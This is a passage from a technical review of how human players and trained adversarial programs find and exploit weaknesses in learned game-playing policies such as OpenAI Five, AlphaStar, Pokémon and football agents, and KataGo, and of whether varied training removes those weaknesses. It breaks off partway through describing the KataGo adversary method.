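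## Do skilled players find weaknesses in other learned game policies?

Skilled players have found repeatable weaknesses in learned policies for Dota 2, StarCraft II and Street Fighter. The Capture the Flag study left open whether people could exploit its agents on familiar maps. DeepMind's testers won on a map that was new to the agents, so the agents may simply have played badly there. The Dota 2 and StarCraft II agents lost on maps they had practised on at length, so people can exploit a policy's weaknesses even on familiar maps.

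The evidence ranges from thousands of public games to a one-sentence account of informal games. Strong players have also faced learned policies in robot table tennis and poker without reporting a lasting way to beat them.

### The tricks that beat OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a square map. Each player controls one character, called a hero. Computer-controlled fighters called creeps advance along three lanes towards the enemy base. Towers guard the lanes, and a team wins by destroying the ancient, the main building in the enemy base.

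OpenAI first trained a bot by self-play on a smaller version of Dota 2, in which two heroes duel in one lane. In August 2017, the bot beat several leading professionals within five days. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes these matches and the ways people found to beat it.

The professional player Pajkatt lost his match against OpenAI's bot 2–1, but won one game by buying a magic wand unusually early. He lured the bot into a fight and then used the wand to restore his health. The bot usually predicted well who would win a fight, but it had never played against an early wand. During training, bots could buy only a few dozen combinations of items, and OpenAI had not included this one.

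OpenAI added the combination and kept training. Three days after Pajkatt's win, the bot beat Sumail, a top player of the one-against-one game, 6–0. Other professionals had expected him to work out how to beat it, but he called it unbeatable. However, he beat the previous day's version 2–1.

At The International, the game's annual world championship, OpenAI also let visitors try to beat the bot by any means they liked. In more than 1,000 games, they found three kinds of exploit:

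- A player could provoke the bot's creeps into a chase just as they appeared. By doing this repeatedly, the player led dozens of creeps around the map, and the bot's tower eventually fell.
- A player could buy two items, an orb of venom and a wind lace, that gave their hero a large speed advantage at the start. This allowed a quick first kill, after which the player needed only one more.
- A very skilled player could kill the bot at the start by landing three to five spells in quick succession.

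The first two tricks probably needed knowledge more than skill, since OpenAI mentions a need for great skill only with the third. OpenAI doesn't report how many games people won, so the success rate of each trick is unknown. Even so, the visitors found weaknesses that Sumail, one of the best specialists in the world, had missed. He had played only nine games, in matches where trying a silly idea could have made him lose, while the visitors played far more games between them with nothing at stake.

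### The line-up that the audience chose

OpenAI then built OpenAI Five to play the full team game, with some restrictions on heroes and items. Five copies of one network each control a hero. In August 2018 the system played a best-of-three match against five strong players, four of whom had played professionally.

Before a game, each team picks its heroes. The network estimated its chance of winning, and OpenAI used this estimate to compare the 11 million possible match-ups and pick good heroes for the bots. According to OpenAI (2018), the estimate was 95% before the first game and 76.2% before the second, and the bots won both in under 25 minutes. For the third game, the audience deliberately chose a bad combination of heroes for the bots. With those heroes, the estimate was 2.9%, and the human team won after almost 36 minutes.

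The audience found conditions in which the policy was likely to lose, but not a habit that an opponent could exploit. A bad line-up would handicap any team, and nobody tested human players with the same heroes. Opponents also couldn't impose the line-up in a normal game. The network's low estimate suggests that people could have repeated the win, but they played only one game against that line-up.

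Later that month, OpenAI Five lost to two professional teams, Big God and paiN Gaming, at The International, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*. OpenAI responded mainly by training the system for much longer.

### Seven thousand public games

On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, 2–0. Alex Irpan, a machine learning blogger, quotes an interview with OG's N0tail after the match. N0tail was sure that his team would win at least one of five more games, and thought it would win very reliably if it played 50. He also believed the bots had flaws in how they handled vision. A Dota 2 team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings.

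A few days later, from 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let anyone who registered play against the bots in an event called the Arena. OpenAI (2019) said beforehand that the purpose was to learn how far people could exploit OpenAI Five or otherwise beat it reliably. OpenAI switched off learning for the event, so every team faced the same frozen policy.

Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that 3,193 teams played 7,257 games against OpenAI Five. It won 7,215 of them (99.4%), although people abandoned 3,140 of the games it won. It lost 42 games to 29 teams. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* adds that the first human win came after 459 games, about six hours into the event.

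The average team played only 2.3 games, so most teams had hardly any time to learn. GamesBeat reports a win rate of 24% for the teams that won at least once. If that figure pools all their games, these 29 teams played about 175 games, or six each. They may have improved with practice, or they may have been better from the start and keener to continue.

One team won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports, its players used split-pushing, which means attacking in several lanes at once, and avoided the large team fights that the bots excelled at. They also killed the bots' creeps before the creeps could reach the team's base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. The players made their heroes invisible to attack buildings and escape, which the bots handled poorly. The bots were also slow to defend their ancient, so the team bought items that do extra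 damage to buildings and destroyed the ancient quickly once it was exposed.

The ten-win team had almost certainly found a strategy that it could repeat. A team with an even chance in every game would win a given set of ten games only once in 1,024 attempts, and even a team that won 74% of its games would have only about a 5% chance. The winning team's use of invisibility also fits N0tail's suspicion about vision.

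Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the "easy-to-execute exploits" that hand-programmed bots suffer from. A column in The Escapist describes one in the 1999 shooter Unreal Tournament. The columnist couldn't beat the game's hardest bot in the open, so he stood beside a narrow passage and fired rockets into it whenever he heard the door at the far end. The bot charged in and died every time. One person could do this after finding the right spot, while the Arena team's strategy needed five people to coordinate for a whole game.

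Brockman may therefore be right that the exploit wasn't easy to execute. But OpenAI had also asked whether people could beat the bots reliably, and one team did. The 99.4% win rate doesn't show this because it averages over thousands of games by teams that didn't know the strategy or couldn't carry it out. Berner and colleagues report the Arena's overall win rate and the number of losses, but not the streak.

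It is less clear how many other teams could have done the same. Players traded ideas for beating the bots on Reddit and Discord, yet GamesBeat reports that only a few other teams won even two or three games in a row. The strategy may have been hard to copy, or others may have learned of it too late, since the event lasted just over three days.

The learned policy may not have caused all of the bots' weaknesses. Hand-written rules controlled some of their behaviour, such as the order in which heroes bought items. Brockman acknowledged on Twitter that these rules were a clear weakness that more training wouldn't fix. He thought the network could still learn to deal with other problems, including invisibility.

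### AlphaStar's live defeat and its anonymous games

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's bases, with much of the map hidden from view. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar program beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. DeepMind announced the results the following month in *AlphaStar* (2019).

These matches gave the professionals little chance to study any one policy. AlphaStar was a group of agents that had trained against one another in a league. In Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019), David Silver, who co-led the project, says DeepMind chose the five least exploitable agents in the league. The professionals apparently faced a different agent in each game, so a habit they noticed in one game might not have appeared in the next.

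MaNa played one more game on 24 January 2019, during a live broadcast, against a new version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. AlphaStar soon had the stronger army and sent it towards MaNa's base. MaNa then flew two units into AlphaStar's base. They couldn't do serious harm, but AlphaStar turned its entire army around to deal with them. MaNa withdrew them when the army arrived, waited for it to leave and attacked again. AlphaStar kept bringing its army home, and MaNa used the time to build an army that could beat it.

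Players call this kind of attack harassment, and it is a standard tactic in games between people. The Escapist's columnist points out that a human opponent could have left a few units at home, built fixed defences, or ignored the raids and attacked as planned.

The camera version that lost to MaNa was a prototype that DeepMind had trained for only seven days. But DeepMind also reports that this version was rated above 7,000 on its internal leaderboard, well above its estimate of MaNa's rating. The agent earned that rating in games against other agents, which evidently didn't expose the weakness enough to lower the rating much. MaNa exploited the weakness repeatedly within one game, but we can't tell from a single game whether the trick would have worked in the next.

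DeepMind tested a later version of AlphaStar on the game's public ranking system in Europe, where it played anonymously. Blizzard Entertainment's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* explains that DeepMind wanted opponents to use their usual mix of strategies. People could opt in to possible matches against AlphaStar, but nobody told them when they were playing it. The system chose the maps and opponents, so a player who beat AlphaStar could not arrange a rematch.

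Some players still worked out which accounts belonged to AlphaStar. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, they noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. In replays, they saw actions that would be extremely difficult for a person. DeepMind then began switching accounts regularly.

The final version of AlphaStar won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players and placed above 99.8% of ranked players. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues acknowledge in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that the test did not directly measure how easily players could exploit AlphaStar over repeated games. They designed it to estimate strength under stable conditions. Hiding AlphaStar's identity helped with this, but it also kept players from learning about AlphaStar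 from one game to the next.

AlphaStar could therefore have this rating and still have weaknesses like the one MaNa had found. DeepMind had meanwhile added agents to the league solely to expose the main agents' flaws, and this may have removed some of those flaws. But in a second DeepMind article, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), MaNa said that as a professional he could still spot weaknesses in the system. Dave Churchill, who organises a competition for StarCraft programs, told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, that AlphaStar remained vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen before.

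### Low kicks in Street Fighter

People and trained adversaries have tested the same set of policies in Street Fighter, a game in which two characters fight until one runs out of health. Ding's Princeton doctoral dissertation, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares five methods for training two-player agents. One resembles AlphaStar's league, and another trains agents against randomly selected earlier versions of themselves.

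Ding froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained an adversary against each one until the adversary stopped improving. The adversaries won between 88% and 100% of games, depending on the method and on which side of the screen the agent played. An adversary only as good as its opponent would win about half. The agents from the league lost 94% of games on either side, slightly fewer than the 99% lost by an agent trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

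People beat the agents with much simpler tactics. The agents blocked when a human player attacked, but players could still win "rather consistently" by defending and landing low kicks at the right moment. Ding doesn't report the number of players or games, the win rate, or whether the adversaries also used low kicks.

These agents were much weaker at their game than OpenAI Five or AlphaStar were at theirs. The built-in opponents beat all but the best few, so a person may have needed little insight to win. Still, the results show that training against a varied population had not removed even a simple weakness, and that both kinds of test can find one in the same agents.

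### Table tennis players who couldn't read a robot

Sony AI's Ace is a robot arm that plays table tennis under official competition rules. *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* (Walia, 2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players but lost both matches against professionals. Sony AI then improved Ace's hardware and training, and the robot played eight professionals from February to April 2026. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports a win rate of 100% against four of them, 0% against one, and mixed results against the other three.

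None of these players reported finding a stroke that reliably beat the robot. Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, said that weaknesses are easy to spot in a human opponent, whose feelings and expectations she can guess, but that she couldn't do this with Ace. Mayuka Taira, who lost to Ace in December 2025, explains in Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read* that she couldn't sense which shots it disliked because it showed no visible reactions.

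Sony AI also designed Ace to be hard to predict. Its network can play nine kinds of shot, combining three directions with three types of spin. The system varies them during a match, so a player who has seen Ace return one ball to the left can't count on the same return next time.

However, these matches are weak evidence that Ace has no such stroke, because they were competitive and mostly against people who had never played the robot. Only one player, Shiomi, had a second session. Ace's win rate against her rose from 75% in February to 100% in March, but each session covered only a few matches. Letting one professional practise against a frozen version of Ace for several days would be more informative.

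Hirano thought that men with stronger serves or more power could break through the robot's defence. The results fit this, since Ace's win rate was at least 75% in every session against women, but 0%, 33%, 50% and 100% against the four men. This weakness would be a limit on what the robot can return rather than a habit that a weaker player could exploit.

*Robot Server* reports that a table tennis robot from Google won every match against beginners and 55% against intermediate players, but none against advanced players. We can't tell from these scores alone whether the advanced players worked out which strokes the robot handled badly or were just better at table tennis.

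### Poker professionals against Pluribus

The poker program Pluribus is a better example of a policy that withstood repeated play. Its developers, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, tested it in 2019 at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, from a group of 13. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study one another's habits and the program's.

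Pluribus won an average of about five big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), and the professionals found no lasting way to beat it. But poker involves a lot of luck, and even after a statistical correction for this, the average win was only about twice its standard error. A weakness that occasionally made Pluribus lose a few chips could easily have gone unnoticed. A weakness as severe as AlphaStar's response to harassment is unlikely, because the professionals had 12 days to play and would probably have found it.

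### How people find a weakness

The players who succeeded worked much as the Capture the Flag testers did. They explored, noticed a response the policy repeated and tested whether they could trigger it. They then rehearsed a plan based on it, and in the public events they could share their findings.

People seem fairly willing to explore, which means trying things that may well lose. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares college students with AI agents built on language models as both learned unfamiliar games. After a round with a lower score, the students reached a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for the agents. The agents more often repeated a strategy that was reliable but not the best available. However, some students stopped experimenting in later rounds of one game, perhaps because it took too much effort. A tester who stops early will miss weaknesses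 that take longer to find.

Players can most easily notice a policy's response when it is large and visible, like an army turning round. Testing whether the response recurs matters because many policies choose their actions partly at random and may not repeat a mistake. MaNa's second raid tested whether AlphaStar would react as it had to the first. If AlphaStar had ignored the second raid, he would have learned that its first reaction didn't predict its next.

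Players who know a weakness still need practice to win by exploiting it. The Capture the Flag testers needed hours of practice to avoid the agents' routes consistently. Angliss and colleagues heard that strong players could also beat their Pokémon agent, but only after playing enough games in a row against it.

When a player shares how to exploit a weakness, others can use it without having to find it themselves. People have also beaten strong Go programs with a method that a trained adversarial program found.

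The design of a test can interrupt the search for weaknesses at any stage. AlphaStar played anonymously, so its opponents struggled to connect what they saw in separate games. Ace's opponents had little time to practise. Players who find no weakness in such a test may not have had a proper chance to look for one.

### Why a frozen policy can't answer

When people find a plan that beats a frozen policy, the policy cannot learn from its defeats. OpenAI Five, for example, chose its actions using only what it had observed in the current game. If a tenth game unfolded exactly like the first, it would give each action the same probability as it did in the first, even after losing all nine earlier games.

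A strategy that wins 80% of games against a frozen policy will keep winning 80%, as long as people carry it out equally well. Against a human team, it would usually become less effective once the opponents recognised it.

People appear to take advantage of weaknesses in a bot's play. *Internal-state criticality in Bayesian-inverse-Bayesian inference* (2026) reanalyses 451 games of repeated rock-paper-scissors between people and bots. People kept up the same pattern of play for longer against bots that were easy to exploit, and changed it sooner against bots that adapted to them. Different people played the two kinds of bot in separate experiments, so the comparison is imperfect.

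A network with memory can adapt to its opponent within a game, to some extent. The version of AlphaStar that Vinyals and colleagues describe receives all its observations since the game began, so in principle it could respond differently to a fifth raid than to the first. It will learn to do so only if opponents in training make such raids often enough for a better response to win more games. The prototype that lost to MaNa had evidently not learned to adapt to repeated raids.

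If a policy can't adapt to a player's strategy by itself, its developers have to change it. OpenAI did this in 2017 by adding the items Pajkatt had used to the bot's training games. The bot's matches were spread over several days, and OpenAI was free to change it between them. The Arena teams played against a policy that stayed the same throughout.

A frozen policy isn't necessarily exploitable. For example, nobody can gain an advantage over a bot that plays rock-paper-scissors evenly at random. Pluribus and Ace also vary their actions, which makes them harder to predict, but this helps only against opponents who rely on prediction. Varying its actions would have done little to help the 2017 Dota 2 bot against an opponent who bought a magic wand early, because the bot misjudged who would win the fight.

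## Does training on varied conditions remove the weaknesses?

Training on varied conditions makes agents better at handling unfamiliar ones, but researchers who then searched for weaknesses still found them. After a player beat OpenAI's first Dota 2 bot by getting a magic wand early, OpenAI added the item to the bot's training games. Varied training is meant to prepare an agent before such defeats, by varying the maps, teams and opponents widely enough that it has already met most of what people will try against it.

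### How many levels an agent needs

An agent that trains in a single maze can learn a list of turns that works only in that maze. With ten mazes, the network can still learn ten lists, as long as it can tell the mazes apart. With thousands, learning how to look for the exit is easier than learning a list for each maze, so training favours the general skill. Procedural generation, in which a program builds levels from random numbers, can produce thousands of levels with little effort. DeepMind's map generator for Capture the Flag also supplied many different maps for training.

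To find out how many levels are enough, researchers train separate agents on, say, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 levels. They score each agent on its own training levels and on new ones, and plot both scores against the number of training levels. The distance between the two curves is the generalisation gap.

In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI published the best-known results on how the number of training levels affects performance on new levels. In CoinRun, a game in which a character runs and jumps towards a coin, agents trained on fewer than about 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels, and some gap remained even at 16,000. Procgen extended the experiment to 16 games, and agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap.

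These are single-player games, so the curves don't measure exploitability. VGC-Bench, the Pokémon project, tested both how well its agents generalised and how exploitable they were.

### Pokémon agents with 1 to 64 teams

In their 2025 preprint, Angliss and colleagues trained agents with 1, 3, 10 or 30 teams. The version they published in May 2026 uses 1, 4, 16 or 64 teams and many more test battles, and some of its results differ.

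In these battles, each player picks four of their six creatures and has two on the field at a time. The players choose their moves simultaneously. Before the battle, they can see almost everything about each other's team except its exact stats. Angliss and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^139 possible teams, and the best strategy depends on both players' teams. The pair of teams therefore matters here as the map does in Capture the Flag.

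The strongest agents first learned to imitate people from more than 700,000 recorded battles, then improved by reinforcement learning, mostly against copies of themselves. Each agent trained with teams from a fixed set. The larger sets contained the smaller ones, so all the agents had practised with one team in common. The researchers repeated the training five times with different teams. They then matched the best agents against each other for 1,000 battles per pairing, once with the common team and once with 72 teams kept out of training.

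| Agents | Wins for the agent with more training teams, using the common team | Wins for the same agent, using unfamiliar teams |
|---|---|---|
| 4 teams against 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 16 teams against 1 | 26% | 63% |
| 64 teams against 1 | 30% | 67% |
| 16 teams against 4 | 41% | 55% |
| 64 teams against 4 | 33% | 58% |
| 64 teams against 16 | 36% | 56% |

The agent trained on more teams always did worse with the common team and better with unfamiliar ones. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the pattern.

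The preprint's results were less consistent. On unfamiliar teams, the 3-team agent lost 45–55 to the 1-team agent, and the 30-team agent lost by the same score to the 10-team agent. Those comparisons used only four unfamiliar teams and 100 battles each, which was probably too few. Training on more teams also seemed to hurt performance on the common team more in the preprint. The preprint's 1-team agent beat its 30-team agent 92–8 on that team, while the newer 1-team agent beat a 64-team agent in only 70% of battles.

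That loss is small given how little the 64-team agent had practised the match-up. If both sides drew their teams independently, as Angliss and colleagues define the game, the common team faced itself in one in 4,096 (64 × 64) of that agent's training battles, compared with one in 16 for the 4-team agent. Both agents still won about 30% of battles against the 1-team agent, which had trained only on that match-up. Much of what they learned with other teams seems to have carried over to it.

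The 1-team agent also began by imitating people who used many different teams, possibly including some of the 72 test teams. This probably helped it on unfamiliar teams and made the benefit of later training on more teams look smaller. However, some test teams closely resembled teams in the 64-team set, which would have helped the 64-team agent. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the average was about 0.5, but the closest matches scored about 0.95.

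The agents played each other, so their scores don't measure either agent's generalisation gap. The scores show that the change of teams weakened the 1-team agent more than the 64-team agent, but both may have played much worse than before the change.

### What the adversaries exploited

Angliss and colleagues also trained adversaries against the best agent from each team set. Some adversaries started with random weights, and others with the weights of the network trained to imitate people. In almost every case, the adversary ended up winning about 100% of its battles.

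The exception was the 1-team agent, which did noticeably better against adversaries that started with random weights. Angliss and colleagues conclude that agents become more exploitable as the number of training teams increases. Their test favoured this result, though, because every adversary trained with the common team. The 1-team agent had trained with that team in every battle, while the 64-team agent had split its training across 64 teams. A fair comparison would also give the 1-team agent unfamiliar teams.

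The result shows that training with 64 teams did not protect an agent from an opponent that could prepare for one known team. The Capture the Flag testers had the same advantage on the fixed map. Nobody has run a test in which the adversary gets new teams in every battle, which would be the equivalent of the changing maps.

The adversaries may have learned a sequence of moves that works only with the common team. Or they may have found a general flaw in their opponent, such as a habit of switching creatures at predictable moments, that an adversary could exploit with almost any team. Scoring the existing adversaries with other teams would be a start, but a low score wouldn't rule out a general flaw, because an adversary that has practised with one team may play others badly. A better test is to train a new adversary with teams drawn at random for each battle.

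A win rate of about 100% also doesn't distinguish between the agents. Measuring how much training an adversary needs, as Timbers and colleagues suggest, would be more informative.

### People against the 1-team agent

Three people played the 1-team agent with the team it was trained on. Angliss and colleagues asked them to look for a way to exploit it over five consecutive games with no time limit. The agent won all five games against an intermediate player and two of five against an advanced one. It also won at least one game against Aaron Traylor, who has competed several times at the game's World Championships, but Angliss and colleagues don't report the full score.

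The testers reported that the agent played noticeably worse in certain situations, and strong players eventually learned to beat it.

Angliss and colleagues call these matches intentionally anecdotal. Five games are too few to measure a win rate, because two wins in five are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%. The advanced player, Jiaheng Hu, also co-wrote the paper and may have known more about the agent than an outside player would.

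It is also unclear which agent the intermediate and advanced players faced. The preprint describes an agent trained against earlier versions of itself, while the published paper describes one trained against its current version, but both report the same scores against these players.

More importantly, nobody played against the 64-team agent. It was weaker with the common team, so people would probably have found it easier to beat there. If the teams had changed every game, they would have had to learn the match-up and the agent's habits at the same time, as the testers did on changing maps.

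### Why variety can miss a rare weakness

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a weakness can survive in varied training. Suppose an agent wins half of its games against copies of itself, but always loses when an opponent uses one particular trick. If opponents use the trick in one of every 1,000 training games, it costs the agent:

0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005

If the agent's win rate fell by a twentieth of a percentage point, researchers would need about four million games before the loss reached twice the standard error. An opponent who uses the trick every time lowers the win rate by all 50 points.

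Reinforcement learning can correct a mistake without measuring the overall win rate, because the agent gets feedback from the games in which the mistake occurs. But the mistake occurs in only one game in 1,000, and training on the other 999 may push the network in a different direction.

Adding maps or teams helps only if it makes the trick more common in training. A new map may do this by accident if it has, say, a long corridor where the trick works well. Otherwise the agent meets the same opponents doing the same things in more places. The Pokémon agents trained with many teams, but their opponents were copies or earlier versions of themselves, so the extra teams didn't expose them to moves that none of them tried.

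### Finding the positions where a football agent fails

A program can search for such rare situations. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduces one called MADRID and applies it to TiZero, the strongest learned policy for a football video game. TiZero's 45 days of training included self-play and a hand-designed series of varied situations. In the full game, TiZero controls ten players and the game's own program controls the goalkeeper.

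MADRID searches over starting positions for the ball and the 20 outfield players. It divides the pitch into 160 cells and, for each cell, looks for the starting position with the ball in that cell where TiZero does worst compared with another policy. Samvelyan and colleagues compared TiZero with 48 earlier versions of itself and the game's three built-in bots.

The measure of failure is regret, which is the score that an agent gives up by not playing better. MADRID estimates it from two matches that start in the same position:

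estimated regret = the other policy's score against TiZero − TiZero's score against itself

Scoring a goal counts as 1, conceding one counts as −1, and the match stops after the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full game. If the other policy scores from a position in which TiZero, playing against itself, neither scores nor concedes, the regret is 1. If the other policy scores and TiZero concedes, the regret is 2, the highest possible. The program moves the players and the ball slightly at random, plays the new position four times with each policy, and keeps it if the average regret is higher than the best so far for that cell.

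From random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero, so TiZero was a little better than the other policies overall. From the positions that MADRID had found, the nominally weaker policy did better than TiZero about 90% of the time and scored against it in about 70% of cases. These positions were spread all over the pitch.

The test on random positions would have missed almost all of this. It is still hard to say how bad the average position in MADRID's collection really is. Football involves a lot of luck, so a search that keeps the highest of many four-match averages will keep some positions because TiZero was unlucky there.

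Samvelyan and colleagues watched the worst cases and found several repeated mistakes:

- TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside, which gave the other side a free kick.
- It sometimes shot into its own goal.
- It shot from narrow angles when a small movement would have given it a better chance.
- It kept the ball when a teammate was in a better position to score.
- Its players always sprinted, and they defended by blocking opponents instead of tackling. In one example, an opponent walked slowly past three defenders and scored.

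A human opponent couldn't use most of MADRID's positions directly, because nobody can place all 20 players before a match. The opponent would have to steer normal play into the right position, and the study didn't test whether that is possible. The slow run is probably the easiest weakness for a person to exploit, because anyone with the ball can slow down. A few matches at walking pace would test this, but the study included no human players.

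### Unfamiliar teammates and opponents

Agents can also fail because of whom they play with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents a set of tests for this. Agents train in a game for as long as their developers like, then play the same game with agents they have never encountered. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the map and rules are deliberately kept familiar to isolate the effect of the new co-players.

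The original version has about 85 tests in 21 games for two to sixteen players. Some games are competitive, some are cooperative, and many mix the two. In Clean Up, for example, players earn rewards by harvesting, but the harvest fails if nobody cleans the river, and each player would rather leave the cleaning to somebody else. The unfamiliar players are designed to behave in particular ways. One of them, for instance, cleans only when others do.

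Leibo and colleagues trained three kinds of agent, and a second version of each that shared its rewards with the other players. In two games that require coordination, two of the reward-sharing agents did about as well in training as their selfish counterparts. With unfamiliar players, the reward-sharing agents' scores fell much closer to those of an agent that acts at random. They had trained only with others who cooperated, so they never learned to protect themselves against players who don't cooperate.

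This did not show in their training scores. But selfish training wasn't always safer. In Clean Up, only the agents that shared rewards learned to do significantly better than random.

Variety within a group of agents can even create a weakness. In a game about running chemical reactions, one group did well in training and in other tests, but badly when every player was a copy of the same agent. Some members had specialised and relied on others to do the rest of the work.

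A Melting Pot test is harder than a random sample of opponents, because people chose the unfamiliar players to cause particular problems, but easier than a best response, because they chose them without looking at the agent under test. How demanding the test is also depends on how many such players a study uses. *RPM* (2022), which proposes a method for coping with new players, selected one test for each of six games, so it sampled unfamiliar players only once per game.

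Leibo and colleagues also trained an agent directly on each test to estimate the highest achievable score. These agents could learn to exploit the unfamiliar players during training, but in some games they did worse than agents that had never met those players. In a version of rock-paper-scissors played on a map and in a king-of-the-hill game, the unfamiliar players were so strong that a beginner got little useful feedback from playing them. Agents trained by self-play had learned against opponents that improved along with them.

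When an adversary trained from scratch fails to beat a policy, the policy may be hard to exploit, or it may just be too strong for an untrained adversary to learn against. The second explanation could also be why the 1-team Pokémon agent held out longer against adversaries that started with random weights. Adversaries that started by imitating people beat it almost every time.

### Choosing the opponent and the map together

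The best evidence that the right kind of variety might remove weaknesses comes from *MAESTRO* (Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues, 2023), which trains an agent on the combinations of opponent and map that it handles worst. The hardest opponent may depend on the map. One who attacks head-on may be dangerous in an open space, while a defensive one may be harder to beat in winding corridors.

Samvelyan and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented regrets for three opponents and four maps:

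| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Map 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| Opponent B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| Opponent C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 0.3 | |

Opponent C and map 3 are the hardest on average, so a training program that chooses opponents and maps separately will pair them, for a regret of 0.4. The agent's worst result is against opponent A on map 1, where its regret is 0.6. Opponent A looks no harder than B on average, and map 1 is one of the two easiest maps, so the program would be unlikely to choose either.

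MAESTRO keeps frozen copies of the agent's earlier versions as opponents and, for each one, a list of maps on which the agent did badly against it. It favours the opponent whose list contains the worst result. About half of the games use a map from that opponent's list, and the agent learns only from these games. The rest use new random maps, which are added to the list if the agent does badly enough on them.

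The program can't calculate the true regret, because a perfect player's score is unknown. In the laser-tag game described below, it substitutes the agent's best score so far on the map. If the agent has never found a good strategy there, the substitute will be too low and the program may fail to detect a serious weakness.

Samvelyan and colleagues tested MAESTRO in two small games, a two-car race and a grid version of laser tag in which each player sees only a five-by-five area ahead and the first to tag the other wins. The agents trained on random maps and tracks, then played on 13 laser-tag maps designed by people and on tracks based on Formula 1 circuits. MAESTRO's agents had better average results than agents trained with six other methods.

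All six of those methods also used varied maps, so this comparison shows the benefit of choosing the variety carefully rather than the benefit of variety itself. In a more direct test, the researchers trained specialists on single laser-tag maps and racetracks, with as many training updates as the MAESTRO agents received. The MAESTRO agents had never seen these maps and tracks, but on average they beat the specialists there.

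In the Pokémon study, the 1-team agent won most of its battles with the team it knew best. This may be because it began by imitating people and already knew many sensible moves, whereas the laser-tag specialists had no human examples and had to discover everything on one map. Samvelyan and colleagues suggest that MAESTRO may help agents explore and keep them from relying too much on the habits of particular opponents. When training on a single map leaves an agent with a poor strategy, more varied training can improve its play even on that map.

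### What MAESTRO's guarantee covers

Samvelyan and colleagues also prove that if MAESTRO's training reaches an equilibrium, the agent's strategy is the best one, on average over the chosen maps, against an opponent who knows each map in advance. At an equilibrium, neither the agent nor the program choosing its games can do better by changing. In the proof, the opponent is a specialist who has played each map many times, which is close to what the Capture the Flag testers became on the fixed map.

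If both players can see the whole state of the game, the result is stronger. The agent plays perfectly on every map the program still uses, so its exploitability on each of those maps is zero. In principle, varied training can therefore remove exploitable weaknesses as well as improve average performance.

However, the proof covers only games between two players with opposite interests, so it doesn't apply to teams of separate agents such as those in Capture the Flag. It also assumes that the program has access to the true regret. It doesn't establish when training will reach an equilibrium, a question that Samvelyan and colleagues list for future work.

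In laser tag, the agent sees only a small part of the map, so only the weaker result applies. The best strategy on average can be bad on a particular map. An agent that can't tell which of two mazes it is in may have to choose the turn that works more often. In the maze where that turn is wrong, an opponent who knows the layout can wait for the agent there.

The experiments don't show how exploitable the MAESTRO agents are, because their opponents were specialists in particular maps and agents trained with other methods. None of these opponents had trained to beat a frozen MAESTRO agent. The Pokémon agents also looked strong against other agents before the adversaries beat them.

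MADRID has not been used to test whether training on the worst combinations leaves fewer bad situations to find. Samvelyan's doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2024), covers both methods, but applies MAESTRO to laser tag and racing and MADRID to football. Running MADRID's search on MAESTRO's agents would test this.

Training an adversary would be a more direct test, and it is practical in laser tag, where training an agent took about seven days on one graphics processor. Researchers could freeze a MAESTRO agent and a specialist, then train adversaries against each, first on the specialist's map and then on random maps. If the adversaries needed much longer to beat the MAESTRO agent than the specialist on both kinds of map, that would be good evidence that MAESTRO's training had made weaknesses harder to exploit, and not just less common.

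## What do trained adversaries find, and do repairs hold?

Trained adversaries have found weaknesses that people had missed for years in very strong programs. Repairs usually stop the attack that prompted them, but new adversaries have then beaten the repaired programs. The best evidence comes from KataGo, a free program for the board game Go. Adversaries also won nearly every game against most of the Pokémon and Street Fighter agents, but KataGo is a harder target because it normally plays far better than any person.

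In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills all of a group's liberties captures it. The game ends when both players pass in a row, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to search through possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that without search KataGo plays like a weak professional, and that with more than 128 visits it plays better than any person.

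### How an adversary learns

Wang and colleagues adapted the method that had trained KataGo itself:

1. They froze KataGo, the victim.
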